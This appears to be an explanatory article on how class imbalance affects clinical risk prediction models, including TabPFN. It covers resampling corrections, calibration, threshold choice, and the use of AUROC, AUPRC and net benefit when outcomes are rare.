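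*The harm of class imbalance corrections for risk prediction models* (van den Goorbergh, van Smeden and colleagues, 2022) argues that class imbalance is not a problem in itself. It attributes the apparent problem to judging models by accuracy and flagging only patients whose predicted risk exceeds 50%. In simulations with a 1% event rate, logistic regression typically had a sensitivity of 0% at that cut-off, even though its predicted risks were correct on average.

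### Five common corrections

Developers usually correct for imbalance by changing the training data, the training procedure or the threshold. The table shows the five common methods applied to the cohort with 50 deaths.

| Method | What it does | Works with a foundation model that nobody refits? |
|---|---|---|
| Class weights | Counts each death 199 times in the training loss | No |
| Undersampling | Keeps all 50 deaths and a random 50 survivors | Yes |
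| Oversampling | Repeats deaths at random until there are 9,950 | Yes |
| SMOTE | Adds 9,900 artificial deaths | Yes |
| Moving the threshold | Flags patients above, say, 5% instead of 50% | Yes |

Class weights change the loss that training minimises, but a tabular foundation model is not trained on the hospital's own table, so there is no loss to weight. McDowell and colleagues point out that users can change only the network's inputs and outputs unless they fine-tune it, which takes considerable resources. Undersampling is practical here because it shrinks the context, and the computation TabPFN needs grows with the square of the context size.

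SMOTE (synthetic minority oversampling technique) creates artificial cases between existing ones. For each patient who died, it finds the most similar patients who also died, usually five. It then picks one of these neighbours and creates an artificial patient whose values lie a random fraction of the way from the first patient's to the neighbour's. If the first patient has a lactate of 4.0 and a systolic pressure of 90, the neighbour has 6.0 and 80, and the fraction is 0.25, the artificial patient has 4.5 and 87.5.

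*Tipping the Balance* (Andersen, Mehdizavareh and colleagues, 2026) warns that SMOTE can create synthetic patients with impossible combinations of laboratory values or meaningless values for categories. SMOTE also finds neighbours using the ordinary distance between rows, which becomes unreliable in tables with hundreds of irrelevant columns.

None of the five methods adds a real event. The 9,900 artificial deaths all come from the same 50 patients, so they contain no new evidence about who dies.

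### How resampling inflates predicted risks

Balancing the training data is a label shift that the developer creates on purpose. *TAFFY* (2026), a paper on another tabular foundation model, gives the general rule for such shifts. *TAFFY* multiplies the probability of each outcome by the factor by which that outcome became more common, then rescales the probabilities so that they sum to 1. For two classes and an original event rate π, balancing therefore changes the odds as follows:

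odds after balancing = original odds × (1 − π) / π

With an event rate of 0.5%, the multiplier for the odds is 199. A patient with a true risk of 2% has odds of 0.0204, which the multiplier raises to 4.06, so the model predicts a risk of 80%. For a patient with the average risk of 0.5%, it predicts 50%.

The calibration intercept measures this kind of error. It is the constant that, if added to the log-odds of every predicted risk, would make the risks correct on average. Zero is ideal, and a negative value means the risks are too high. If the rule holds, a model trained on balanced data should have an intercept of −ln((1 − π)/π).

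Van den Goorbergh and colleagues simulated 24 scenarios, each 2,000 times, with 2,500 or 5,000 patients and between 3 and 24 predictors. After correction for imbalance, the median intercepts were −0.7 or lower at an event rate of 30%, −2.1 or lower at 10%, and −4.5 or lower at 1%. The rule gives −0.85, −2.20 and −4.60 for these rates. Without correction, the medians were between −0.05 and 0.03.

Results on real data closely match the expected values, which are calculated from the event rates. The first row below comes from van den Goorbergh and colleagues' case study, and the others come from Andersen and colleagues, who compared models on ten clinical datasets with 605,842 patients in total.

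| Outcome | Model | Event rate | Intercept on original data | Expected after undersampling | Found after undersampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ovarian cancer | Logistic regression | 19.2% | 0.06 | −1.44 | −1.50 |
| Raised ketones in type 1 diabetes | TabPFN | 21.6% | 0.07 | −1.29 | −1.31 |
| Self-reported diabetes | Neural network | 13.9% | −0.09 | −1.82 | −1.83 |
| Death within 48 hours in intensive care | Gradient-boosted trees | 4.6% | −0.05 | −3.03 | −3.16 |
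| Undiagnosed type 2 diabetes | XGBoost | 4.0% | −0.20 | −3.18 | −3.42 |

Predicting low blood sugar in the coming week is the one task that does not fit the rule. After undersampling, XGBoost's intercept was −1.02, while the rule gives −2.24, but the model's other scores suggest that the event rate in the test data was well above the stated 9.6%.

The TabPFN row matters most for choosing a foundation model. Halving or doubling the share of positive rows in TabPFN's context shifts its predicted risks in the same way as retraining shifts those of a tree-based model, even though the network isn't refitted. But oversampling made TabPFN's predicted risks too low and reduced its AUROC from 0.78 to 0.75. McDowell and colleagues suggest that the model fits the repeated rows too closely. If so, a new patient who doesn't match one of the repeated patients would get too low a risk. These results come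 from a single dataset with 1,768 measurements, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

### What developers get in return

Balancing inflates predicted risks, and Van den Goorbergh and colleagues found that it did not help models rank patients. The median AUROC without correction was never lower than with any of the three resampling methods. In their case study of 3,369 premenopausal women with an ovarian tumour, AUROC was 0.79 to 0.80 whatever the method.

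Balancing raised the sensitivity of logistic regression at the 50% cut-off from 31% to 69–75%, but lowered specificity from 96% to 74–78%. Lowering the cut-off on the uncorrected model to 19.2%, the event rate in the training data, gave results in the same ranges. This follows from the formula. A risk of 50% after balancing means odds of 1, which correspond to original odds of π/(1 − π), or a risk equal to the event rate, π. Balancing the data and keeping a 50% cut-off is therefore roughly the same decision rule as leaving the data alone and flagging everyone whose predicted risk is above the event rate.

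Hospitals seldom want that rule. At an event rate of 0.5%, it implies that 199 false alarms are acceptable for one true positive. Choosing a threshold by the harm of each kind of mistake, as in the ADNEX example, requires accurate risk estimates. In the ovarian cancer example, the models trained on balanced data had a negative net benefit at thresholds of 30% and above, so using them to select women for surgery would have been worse than operating on nobody.

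These simulations covered only logistic regression with independent, normally distributed predictors. Carriero and colleagues (2025) later ran simulations with several machine learning algorithms. According to *SMOTE 25 Years of Magic* (2026), a review of the method, they found that models without correction were always calibrated as well as or better than corrected models, and that recalibration could not always repair the corrected ones. The review also describes 1,566 models developed and externally validated on four health databases. Random over- and undersampling generally did not raise AUROC and led to overestimated risks. Across the datasets of Andersen and colleagues, the typical change in AUROC was between −0.002 and −0.01.

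A developer could easily miss the damage to predicted risks. None of the 71 empirical SMOTE studies examined in *SMOTE 25 Years of Magic* reported a measure of calibration.

Resampling can also inflate a model's scores if researchers balance the data they use to evaluate it. *A TabPFN-based prediction system for refractive error and dry eye comorbidity* reports an average cross-validated AUROC of 0.990 for TabPFN after SMOTE and 0.97 without it. The AUPRC was 0.997 on the training set but 0.828 on the internal test set. Artificial patients closely resemble the real ones they are generated from, so if the two end up in different folds, the model is tested on near copies of its training data. Random guessing also gives an AUPRC of 0.5 on a balanced set, which makes a high AUPRC much easier to reach.

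### Disagreement about trees

Some newer evidence is more favorable to SMOTE. In *The Hidden Cost of Resampling*, Liu (2026) tested random forests and gradient boosting on five public datasets with 1.9 to 70 negatives per positive. Liu measured expected calibration error, the average gap between predicted and actual risk across groups of cases with similar predictions. SMOTE raised this error by only 0.009, and Liu judges that gains in ranking typically outweigh the loss of calibration. On the most imbalanced dataset, undersampling raised the error from 0.008 to 0.395.

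The results of Andersen and colleagues partly support this. For death in intensive care, gradient-boosted trees had an intercept of −0.36 with SMOTE, far better than the −3.16 with undersampling. For coronary artery disease with logistic regression, the two methods were almost equally bad, at −2.05 and −2.12. SMOTE probably shifted the trees' predictions less because trees can confine the artificial cases to the small regions between real ones, leaving the predicted risks of most other patients nearly unchanged. Logistic regression cannot do this because it has only one weight per column. However, SMOTE did not improve ranking with trees either.

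The altered event rate explains the harm from undersampling better than a shortage of training data, which Liu largely blames. With 70 negatives per positive, balancing alone would raise the average predicted risk from about 1.4% to near 50% if the model ranked poorly, and to a lower but still badly inflated figure if it ranked well. Liu reports that the standard correction for a changed event rate fixes undersampled models, which it could not do if the main problem were a lack of data. The same correction fails for SMOTE, because SMOTE changes the features of positive cases as well as how common they are.

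Undersampling can still leave too little data to fit a model reliably, depending on the number of events. In one of van den Goorbergh and colleagues' scenarios, there were about 25 events among 2,500 patients. Undersampling left about 50 rows for 24 predictors, and ordinary logistic regression often failed to converge.

Two tasks from Andersen and colleagues show a similar contrast at event rates of about 2–3%:

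- Cardiovascular death in people with prediabetes had between 150 and 180 events (the paper gives two different rates). Undersampling lowered the AUROC of logistic regression from 0.73 to 0.65.
- Low blood sugar in eICU had about 68,000 events among 3.7 million measurements. Undersampling raised the AUROC of a random forest from 0.88 to 0.91, although AUPRC fell from 0.22 to 0.19.

This evidence is only suggestive, because the models differ as well as the event counts, and the test set for cardiovascular death cannot have contained many deaths. Still, a team with 50 events has no good reason to discard most of its negative rows. A team with tens of thousands of events can do so to save computing time, provided it then divides the predicted odds by the factor by which discarding rows inflated them.

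### Thresholds and resampling with TabPFN-2.5

McDowell and colleagues compared four corrections on their 11 generic datasets. The context had 100, 500 or 1,000 rows, of which 5%, 10%, 20% or 30% belonged to the rarer class. The test set always had 500 rows from each class. Worst-class accuracy is the accuracy on whichever class the model predicts less well.

| Correction | Balanced accuracy | Worst-class accuracy |
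|---|---|---|
| None (50% cut-off) | 0.710 | 0.446 |
| Threshold at the context's event rate | 0.793 | 0.729 |
| Undersampling | 0.779 | 0.737 |
| Artificial rows from TabPFGen, a generator based on TabPFN | 0.691 | 0.407 |
| Oversampling | 0.621 | 0.259 |

Moving the threshold takes almost no computation and gave the best balanced accuracy. Undersampling came close with far fewer rows, which suggests that most majority-class rows added little. Oversampling did worst, consistent with the drop in AUROC that Andersen and colleagues found for TabPFN. No correction could help where the columns contained almost no information. On numerai28.6, balanced accuracy was 0.500 without correction and 0.504 with the adjusted threshold.

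The paper goes further and describes TabPFN as biased towards the majority class when its context is imbalanced. It bases this on calibration curves in which the rarer class occurred more often than TabPFN predicted. But those curves compare predictions from an imbalanced context with outcomes in a balanced test set, which would make even a perfect model look strongly biased. Suppose that 10% of the context rows are positive and the model gives a new row a risk of 30%, which is exactly right for data with that event rate. In a test set where half the rows are positive, the odds for such rows rise from 0.43 to 3.86, so 79% of them are positive.

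The threshold results, however, suggest that TabPFN does not systematically give rare outcomes too little probability. McDowell and colleagues found that balanced accuracy peaked with the threshold at about the context's event rate, which is where it peaks for a model with correct risks. If TabPFN's risks were too low, the best threshold would have been lower. Testing for bias requires test rows with the same event rate as the context. The ketone data from Andersen and colleagues meet this condition, and TabPFN's calibration intercept there was 0.07, which is close to ideal and means the predicted risks were slightly low. But the event rate in those data was 21.6%, so it is still unclear how TabPFN behaves at 3% or below.

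The experiment also shows that the effect of having few positive cases can easily be mistaken for the effect of class imbalance. With 25 context rows on the chess dataset, AUROC was much lower when 10% of the rows were positive than when half were. But 10% of 25 rows is only two or three positive cases, which would be too few to learn from even in a balanced table.

### DistPFN

Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Label Shift in Tabular In-Context Learning via Test-Time Posterior Adjustment*, make a similar claim of majority-class bias and propose a correction called DistPFN. It adjusts the predicted probabilities without retraining the model and without an estimate of the new event rate. Papernotes, a site that summarises research papers, gives the rule as:

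adjusted p(y) ∝ p(y)² / (share of class y in the context)

With two classes, DistPFN's rule doubles the distance between each patient's predicted risk and the context's event rate on the log-odds scale. If 10% of the context rows are positive, a predicted risk of 10% stays the same, 5% becomes 2.4%, and 30% becomes 62%. The rule doesn't change the order of the patients, so AUROC stays the same. In this example, a 50% threshold on the adjusted risks flags the same patients as a 25% threshold on the original risks.

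Lee and colleagues tested DistPFN on 253 generic datasets. They created a label shift by resampling the training rows to make rare classes more common, and left the test rows unchanged. At the strongest shift, DistPFN raised the accuracy of TabPFN version 2 from 72.7% to 76.9%. When there was no shift, accuracy was 81.8% with or without DistPFN, while two older methods that estimate the new event rate lowered it by more than a percentage point. DistPFN therefore has an advantage when the user does not know whether the event rate has changed. On two naturally shifted tables from TableShift, a version of DistPFN that adapts the strength of the correction produced smaller gains, from 58.9% to 60.0% for diabetes and from 79.5% to 79.9% for income.

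These results do not establish that TabPFN is unusually biased. Without adjustment, its accuracy averaged 77.5% across the shifts, compared with 71.7% for CatBoost, and it had fallen less from its unshifted level. Some of the loss may also come from repeated rows, which TabPFN handles badly. Its accuracy fell from 81.8% to 79.7% even when all rows were resampled with equal weight. On an imbalanced dataset with no shift, TabPFN put 98.3% of the test rows in the majority class, but a correct model would do much the same if few rows had a risk above 50%.

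DistPFN's rule can be harmful for clinical risks. In the earlier lactate example, a patient with a high lactate has a 30% risk at hospital A, where the event rate is 10%, and a 7% risk at the second hospital, where the rate is 2%. Given hospital A's patients as context, a correct model would predict 30%, and DistPFN would raise this to 62%. The rule has no information about whether the outcome became rarer or more common. A hospital that knows its own event rate can instead use the standard label-shift formula, which gives 7% at the second hospital.

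### Deaths after surgery

*Precision vs recall in surgical AI* (Cui, He and colleagues, 2026) compared TabPFN with five conventional models on six surgical tasks, without resampling and with a 50% cut-off. One task was to predict death in hospital using VitalDB, a public database of 6,388 operations in Seoul (Lee, Park and colleagues, 2022, *VitalDB, a high-fidelity multi-parameter vital signs database in surgical patients*). The task used 815 higher-risk patients, of whom 14.4% died. The death rate of about 0.9% mentioned in the article is for the whole database.

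These figures conflict. A rate of 14.4% means about 117 deaths, but *Beyond static risk scores* reports only 57 in-hospital deaths in all of VitalDB. *Machine Learning Approach Using Routine Immediate Postoperative Laboratory Values* reports 402 among 5,940 patients. The three studies evidently defined death differently, or at least one of them made an error, so we can learn little from the results about predicting an outcome with a 0.9% event rate.

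TabPFN had the highest AUROC, 0.882. Everyone it flagged died, but it flagged only 26.6% of those who died. The test set held a fifth of the patients, so this was about six of 23 deaths. A positive predictive value of 100% from six patients is weak evidence. Logistic regression flagged 73.9% of those who died, but about three quarters of its alerts were false.

Cui and colleagues conclude that TabPFN may be unsuitable for rare outcomes when missing a case does serious harm. The choice of cut-off is a simpler explanation for the deaths it missed. TabPFN ranked the patients best, so a lower cut-off would have found more deaths, probably with fewer false alarms than logistic regression. The comparison may also have been unequal. On a task where 74.4% of patients needed intensive care, logistic regression classified only 63.5% correctly, fewer than if it had flagged everyone. Balanced class weights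 would produce that pattern, although the article does not mention any.

A larger task in the same study helps to separate the effect of scarcity from that of the cut-off. Of its 9,876 patients, 19.8% had slow breathing or a slow heart rate after surgery (the article uses both terms for the outcome). Positive cases were not scarce, at nearly 2,000, and TabPFN's predicted risks closely matched the observed rates. Yet it flagged only 2.3% of the patients who had the outcome. Its AUROC was just 0.649, and a well-calibrated model that separates patients this weakly would be expected to give very few of them a risk above the 50% cut-off.

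The predicted risks of death in VitalDB were less accurate. All the patients with a predicted risk above about 40% died, which is more deaths than the model predicted. The model therefore underestimated their risk, although Cui and colleagues call this extreme overestimation. With 23 deaths spread over ten risk groups of about 16 patients each, the calibration curve is too noisy to show whether TabPFN generally underestimates the risk of rare outcomes.

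*Clinical Validation Of Tabpfn-2.5* (Aljawawdeh, 2026) reports a more favourable result. Without tuning, TabPFN-2.5 predicted death in hospital within 30 days of surgery with an AUROC of 0.893, similar to that of an existing clinical scorecard, which is a much simpler tool.

### Sudden cardiac death in 992 patients

In *Validation of accurate predictions on small data with a tabular foundation model*, Tran (2025) tested TabPFN on a table of the size its developers recommend. The data cover 992 patients with chronic heart failure, 94 of whom died suddenly from a cardiac cause. That is nearly twice the 50 events in 10,000 admissions with an event rate of 0.5%. Tran compared TabPFN with random forests, XGBoost and CatBoost, and used SMOTE for those three but not for TabPFN.

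In cross-validation, TabPFN was significantly better than the other models. On separate test patients, all four models performed close to chance, and their ranking reversed. Tran concludes that advantages on benchmarks may not transfer to specialised medical tasks.

The failure of all four models is more informative than the reversal. If a fifth of the patients were in the test set, it contained about 19 sudden deaths, and the 95% interval around an AUROC of 0.5 would extend roughly 0.14 in each direction. Models whose true AUROCs differed by 0.05 could easily rank in any order. Using SMOTE for only some of the models makes the comparison even harder to interpret. A hospital with a similar dataset could not use one held-out fifth of it to choose between TabPFN and CatBoost. It would have to pool events from more hospitals or years to make a meaningful comparison.

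## How rare outcomes distort performance measures

A low event rate also changes how a team should read a model's test results, even if the training data included plenty of events. Suppose a hospital admits 10,000 patients, 1% of whom die, and a model makes one prediction per admission. The model flags 80% of the patients who die (its sensitivity) and leaves 90% of survivors unflagged (its specificity).

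| | Died | Survived | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 80 | 990 | 1,070 |
| Not flagged | 20 | 8,910 | 8,930 |

Only 80 of the 1,070 alerts are correct, a positive predictive value of 7.5%, so staff would see about 12 false alerts for every true one. The model classifies 8,990 patients correctly, an accuracy of 89.9%. A model that never raises an alert would have an accuracy of 99% but would miss every patient who has the outcome.

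### How the event rate determines positive predictive value

Let π be the event rate. The share of all patients who have the outcome and get flagged is sensitivity × π. The share who get flagged without having the outcome is (1 − specificity) × (1 − π). Positive predictive value is the first share divided by the sum of both:

positive predictive value = sensitivity × π / [sensitivity × π + (1 − specificity) × (1 − π)]

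In the example, positive predictive value is 0.008 / (0.008 + 0.099), or 7.5%. At an event rate of 10%, the same sensitivity and specificity give 800 true and 900 false alerts, which raises it to 47%.

The formula is easier to remember in odds. An alert multiplies a patient's odds of the outcome by sensitivity / (1 − specificity), which is 0.80 / 0.10 = 8 here. At a 1% event rate the odds go from 1:99 to 8:99, and at 10% they go from 1:9 to 8:9. The odds after an alert differ only because the patients' starting risks differ.

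A model with 80% sensitivity needs a specificity of 91.1% for half of its alerts to be correct at a 10% event rate. At a 1% event rate it needs 99.2%, which allows only 80 false alerts among 9,900 survivors. *Performance metrics in machine learning* (Baygin, Dogan and Tuncer, 2026) applies the running example's sensitivity and specificity to six event rates. At the lowest rate, 0.1%, the positive predictive value is 0.8%, or about 125 false alerts for each true one.

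### AUROC stays the same and AUPRC does not

AUROC is the area under a curve that plots sensitivity against 1 − specificity at every threshold. The running example, with 80% sensitivity and 90% specificity, is one point on such a curve. Changing the event rate does not move this point if the distribution of scores stays the same among patients with the event and among those without it. If the scores in both groups follow bell curves of equal width, the curve through this point has an AUROC of 0.93. The table shows what happens to the other measures when the event rate changes.

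| Measure | Event rate 1% | 10% | 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| Specificity | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| Balanced accuracy | 85% | 85% | 85% |
| AUROC | 0.93 | 0.93 | 0.93 |
| Accuracy | 89.9% | 89.0% | 85.0% |
| Positive predictive value | 7.5% | 47% | 89% |
| F1 | 0.14 | 0.59 | 0.84 |
| AUPRC | 0.32 | 0.71 | 0.93 |

An AUROC of 0.93 is therefore possible whether alerts are almost always wrong or almost always right. TREWS, a sepsis alert system used in American hospitals, is a milder case. *Transforming sepsis management* (Papareddy, Jessurun Lobo and colleagues, 2025) reports that TREWS had an AUROC of 0.88 in a prospective evaluation at five hospitals, but only about 27% of its alerts were correct.

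Richardson, Trevizani and colleagues (2024) showed the same pattern by simulation in *The receiver operating characteristic curve accurately assesses imbalanced datasets*. They created three models of different quality and tested each on 10,000 cases with 1, 9 or 99 negatives per positive, repeating each test 1,000 times. Each model's median AUROC stayed constant and the order of the models did not change, but AUPRC changed drastically. In a further simulation, the same point on one model's ROC curve corresponded to a positive predictive value of 0.87 with 9 negatives per positive and 0.39 with 99.

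Because AUPRC depends on the event rate, it cannot show whether a model works better in one cohort than in another with a different rate. In the comparison by Pham and colleagues, XGBoost had almost the same AUROC for sepsis in MIMIC-IV as for urinary infection in eICU, but its AUPRC was about three times as high for sepsis. Sepsis was also at least six times as common, which could explain much of the difference in AUPRC.

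Adjusting AUPRC for the score of random guessing, which equals the event rate, does not remove the effect of the event rate. In the running example, subtracting the event rate gives 0.31 at 1% and 0.61 at 10%, so the model looks better where the outcome is more common. Dividing by the event rate gives 32 and 7, which reverses the order. Richardson and colleagues tested both adjustments and a rescaling to the range from 0 to 1, and none removed the effect.

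### The dispute over AUPRC

Many researchers nevertheless prefer AUPRC to AUROC when the outcome is rare. *ESR Essentials*, a set of recommendations from the European Society of Medical Imaging Informatics, calls AUPRC far more informative in such cases and warns that AUROC can be misleadingly high. *Comparison of Multimodal Deep Learning Approaches for Predicting Clinical Deterioration*, a study of hospital ward patients, used AUPRC as its primary measure on the grounds that a model that seldom predicts the outcome correctly can still have high accuracy and few false positives relative to the number of negatives.

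That argument is a valid objection to accuracy but not to AUROC, which also depends on sensitivity. A model that ranks patients at random has an AUROC of 0.5 however rare the outcome is. The better argument for the common advice is that AUROC is a poor guide to the number of false alerts. In the running example, halving the false alerts from 990 to 495 lowers the false positive rate only from 10% to 5% but raises positive predictive value from 7.5% to 13.9%.

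McDermott, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance*, reject the advice. They show that the two measures differ in which ranking mistakes they penalise most, and that this difference does not depend on class imbalance:

AUROC = 1 − average of FPR(t)

AUPRC = 1 − (1 − π) × average of [FPR(t) / flagged(t)]

Both averages run over the scores t of the patients who have the outcome. FPR(t) is the share of patients without the outcome who score above t, and flagged(t) is the share of all patients who score above t. Dividing by flagged(t) gives more weight to false positives near the top of the ranking, where few patients are flagged.

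In a hypothetical example, a model ranks ten patients by risk, and the two who die are ranked second and sixth. Moving either of them up one place would improve the ranking.

| Places of the two patients who die | AUROC | AUPRC |
|---|---|---|
| 2 and 6 | 0.69 | 0.42 |
| 1 and 6 | 0.75 | 0.67 |
| 2 and 5 | 0.75 | 0.45 |

AUPRC here is the average of the positive predictive values at the ranks of the two deaths. For the first row, this is (1/2 + 2/6) / 2. Both improvements raise AUROC by the same amount, but the one at the top of the ranking raises AUPRC about seven times as much as the other.

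AUPRC gives more weight to mistakes among the patients the model ranks highest. Whether that is desirable depends on how the hospital will use the model. If a specialist team can visit only the five patients with the highest predicted risk, mistakes at the top matter most and AUPRC has roughly the right emphasis. If the model screens for a disease that doctors must not miss, the threshold will be low, and the mistake that matters is ranking patients with the disease far down the list. McDermott and colleagues recommend AUROC for such screening and for comparing models when nobody has decided how to use them. They recommend AUPRC when false positives are much worse than missed cases and fairness between groups is not a concern, as in choosing molecules for expensive laboratory tests.

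They worry that choosing models by AUPRC is unfair because it favours improvements in groups with high event rates, whose patients fill the top of the ranked list. They simulated two groups with event rates of 5% and 1% and repeatedly picked the change that most improved overall AUPRC. This improved ranking mainly in the first group, and under one procedure it made ranking worse in the second. Choosing by AUROC improved ranking in both groups. The evidence from real data is weaker. With XGBoost on four public datasets, results were mixed where the groups had similar event rates. The bias towards the group with the higher rate grew as the rates diverged, but this trend rests on only eight combinations of dataset and patient attribute.

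McDermott and colleagues also searched more than 1.5 million papers and found 424 that repeat the common advice. Of these, 167 cite no source, and another 135 cite only papers that do not make the claim. The most frequently cited paper, by Davis and Goadrich, says that ROC curves can look too optimistic when classes are very unequal. It does not say that the area under the precision-recall curve is a better basis for choosing a model than the area under the ROC curve.

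Van Calster and colleagues prefer AUROC to AUPRC in their guidance, *Evaluation of performance measures in predictive artificial intelligence models* (*The Lancet Digital Health*, 2025). They do not consider AUROC misleading, because it measures only how well a model separates patients with and without the outcome. They object that AUPRC has no clear interpretation, depends on the event rate and leaves out the patients whom the model correctly does not flag. They recommend reporting AUROC with a calibration plot, a measure of clinical usefulness such as net benefit, and a plot of the predicted risks in each outcome group.

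The two sides disagree less than it seems, since both accept that AUROC alone cannot show whether alerts will be useful. AUPRC cannot show this either, because it averages over thresholds that the hospital will never use. *Benchmarking Open-Source Pathology Foundation Models for Breast Cancer Biomarker Prediction* argues that AUPRC is essential, but also that a clinician needs the positive predictive value at the chosen threshold. Its main example is a tumour marker present in 21% of slides, for which the models had AUROCs of 0.71–0.74 and AUPRCs of 0.41–0.45. With bell-shaped scores, an AUROC of 0.725 at that event rate would imply an AUPRC of about 0.42, so AUPRC added almost no information beyond AUROC.

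AUPRC adds information when two models have similar AUROCs but differ among the patients they rank as highest risk, as in the HIPE infection task. Comparing them on the same patients is fair because the event rate is the same for both. Richardson and colleagues suggest another option, the area under only the part of the ROC curve where the false positive rate is below a limit such as 10%. This measure also focuses on the highest-risk patients and does not change with the event rate. Van Calster and colleagues object that any such limit is arbitrary unless it reflects the consequences of the mistakes.

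### F1, balanced accuracy and balanced test sets

F1 combines sensitivity and positive predictive value, so it depends on the event rate too, and it leaves out true negatives. Baygin and colleagues give an example with 90 true positives, 10 missed cases and 10 false positives, where F1 is 0.90 whether there are 10,000 true negatives or none. In another of their examples, F1 rises from 0.73 to 0.98 only because they treat the common class as the positive one.

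Choosing an alert threshold by F1 can increase misclassification cost, the weighted total of missed cases and false alarms. Baygin and colleagues simulated a test at a 10% event rate, weighting a missed case 20 times as heavily as a false alarm. The threshold with the best F1 had a misclassification cost of 473.5 per 1,000 cases, compared with 279.5 for a threshold chosen to minimise that cost. F1 is also the only one of the 32 measures in Van Calster and colleagues' guidance that fails both of their criteria. The first is that a measure should be proper, meaning that a model with incorrect risks cannot be expected to outscore one with the correct risks. The second is that it should either describe statistical performance alone or properly account for misclassification costs.

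Balanced accuracy, the average of sensitivity and specificity, has the opposite weakness. It is 85% in every column of the earlier table, even where the alerts are useless. It also implicitly weights errors in the same way as balanced training data with a 50% cut-off. At a 1% event rate, one missed death counts as much as 99 false alerts. A model with 99% sensitivity and 71% specificity would also score 85%. Compared with the model in the running example, it would detect 19 more deaths but raise 1,881 more false alerts, or 99 for each additional death detected.

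Some researchers test models on equal numbers of patients with and without the outcome. With 100 deaths and 100 survivors, the model in the running example produces 80 true and 10 false alerts, a positive predictive value of 89%. On a ward with a 1% event rate, its positive predictive value would be about one-twelfth of that.

Sensitivity, specificity and AUROC remain valid in such a test if the researchers picked the patients in each group at random, and the formula above then gives the positive predictive value for any event rate. If they chose unusually healthy survivors, the measured specificity will be too high and the formula will not correct it. Discarding most of the survivors also makes the estimates less precise. Ten false alerts among 100 survivors are compatible with a true false positive rate of 5.5% to 17.4%. At a 1% event rate, the positive predictive value could therefore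 be from 4.4% to 12.8%. Keeping all 9,900 survivors would narrow that range to 7.1% to 7.9%.

A competition to detect early cancerous changes in the oesophagus shows how large the difference can be. The models read images, not tables, but the arithmetic is the same. *Development and evaluation of CADe systems in low-prevalence setting* (Jaspers, Caetano et al., 2026) describes a test set of more than 26,000 images, 12% of which showed such changes. At 90% sensitivity, the winning model had a positive predictive value of 32%. The organisers also drew repeated samples with one positive image per 100 negatives, the ratio they expect in routine surveillance. In these samples, the winning model's median positive predictive value fell to 3.5%, close to the 3.3% that the formula predicts. The event rate also affected the ranking by AUPRC. The winning model led on the full test set, but another team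 had the highest median AUPRC in the samples.

### How uncertain an AUROC is with few events

A rare outcome also leaves few events in the test data, which makes any measure less certain. Hanley and McNeil published a widely used formula for the standard error of an AUROC in 1982. With A for the AUROC, n₁ for the number of patients with the outcome and n₀ for the number without it, the formula is:

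standard error = √{ [A(1 − A) + (n₁ − 1)(Q₁ − A²) + (n₀ − 1)(Q₂ − A²)] / (n₁n₀) }

Q₁ = A / (2 − A)

Q₂ = 2A² / (1 + A)

Q₁ is the chance that two random patients with the outcome both score above one without it, and Q₂ is the chance that one random patient with the outcome scores above two without it. The formulas for Q₁ and Q₂ assume that the scores follow a particular distribution, so the result is an approximation.

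If a model has an AUROC of 0.80 on 2,000 patients with 20 events, the standard error is 0.060 and the 95% interval runs from 0.68 to 0.92, which could mean either a mediocre model or an excellent one. With 200 events among 20,000 patients, the standard error is 0.019 and the interval runs from 0.76 to 0.84.

As in training, the number of events matters far more than the number of patients. When survivors far outnumber deaths, the standard error of the AUC is close to √[(Q₂ − A²) / n₁], so testing the model on 20 deaths among 200,000 patients would still give a 95% confidence interval of 0.68 to 0.92. Sensitivity is just as uncertain. If a model flags 16 of 20 patients who die, the 95% confidence interval for its sensitivity is 58% to 92%.

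These intervals are wide compared with the gaps between leading models. Most of the AUROC differences that Shaktah and colleagues found between TabPFN and the best conventional method were within 0.02. Estimating a single AUROC of 0.80 to within 0.02 would take nearly 700 events, or almost 70,000 patients at a 1% event rate.

Comparing two models on the same patients needs fewer events. If the test set happens to contain many patients whose deaths are hard to predict, both models will score worse, and much of that bad luck cancels out when one AUROC is subtracted from the other. For two models with equal standard errors and a correlation r between their AUROCs, the standard error of the difference is:

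standard error of the difference = standard error × √[2(1 − r)]

The correlation is zero if each model is tested on different patients. The last column below uses an assumed correlation of 0.9, which is plausible for two good models that use the same data.

| Events | Patients | 95% interval for an AUROC of 0.80 | Margin for a difference, separate patients | Margin for a difference, same patients |
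|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 2,000 | 0.68–0.92 | ±0.166 | ±0.052 |
| 200 | 20,000 | 0.76–0.84 | ±0.052 | ±0.017 |

When two models are tested on the same patients, a gap of 0.02 is just large enough to detect with 200 events but too small to detect with 20. The correlation varies between pairs of models, so researchers should estimate it from their own data. Baygin and colleagues recommend DeLong's method, which estimates the correlation between two AUROCs, and bootstrapping (recalculating a measure on many random resamples of the test data) for measures such as AUPRC and F1.

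The oesophagus competition shows that rankings can be unstable even with more than 200 events. Each resample contained about 232 positive images, and the overall winner had the best AUROC in only 60% of the resamples. The true uncertainty is probably greater, because every resample used the same negative images.

### Net benefit and decision curves

None of these measures settles whether a positive predictive value of 7.5% is good enough. If an alert asks a nurse to take another set of vital signs, 12 false alerts per true one may be acceptable. If it leads to a transfer to intensive care, they are not. Net benefit, which the ADNEX example used for ovarian tumours, includes this judgement through the threshold t:

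net benefit = true positives / n − (false positives / n) × t / (1 − t)

Here n is the number of patients. At a threshold of 5%, each false alert counts 1/19 as much as a true one, so the running example gives:

(80 − 990/19) / 10,000 = 0.0028

The alerts are therefore worth the same as 28 correct alerts per 10,000 admissions with no false ones. Raising no alerts has a net benefit of 0, and flagging everyone has a net benefit of (100 − 9,900/19) / 10,000, or −0.042, so the model is better than both.

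At the 10% threshold from the ADNEX example, the same 1,070 alerts would have a net benefit of −0.0030, so the hospital would do better without them. The alerts would break even at a threshold of 7.5%, which is the model's positive predictive value. In general, alerts are better than none only if their positive predictive value is higher than the threshold.

Net benefit also depends on the event rate, which is the highest value it can take. At a 10% event rate and a 5% threshold, the running example scores 0.075. Flagging every patient would score 0.053, so the model adds only 0.023. Flores, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities*, point out that net benefit gives a true positive the same value however harmful the mistakes are. They also criticise it for assuming a single known event rate. They propose a score that averages performance over the event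 rates a hospital might plausibly have, which would suit a hospital that does not yet know its own.

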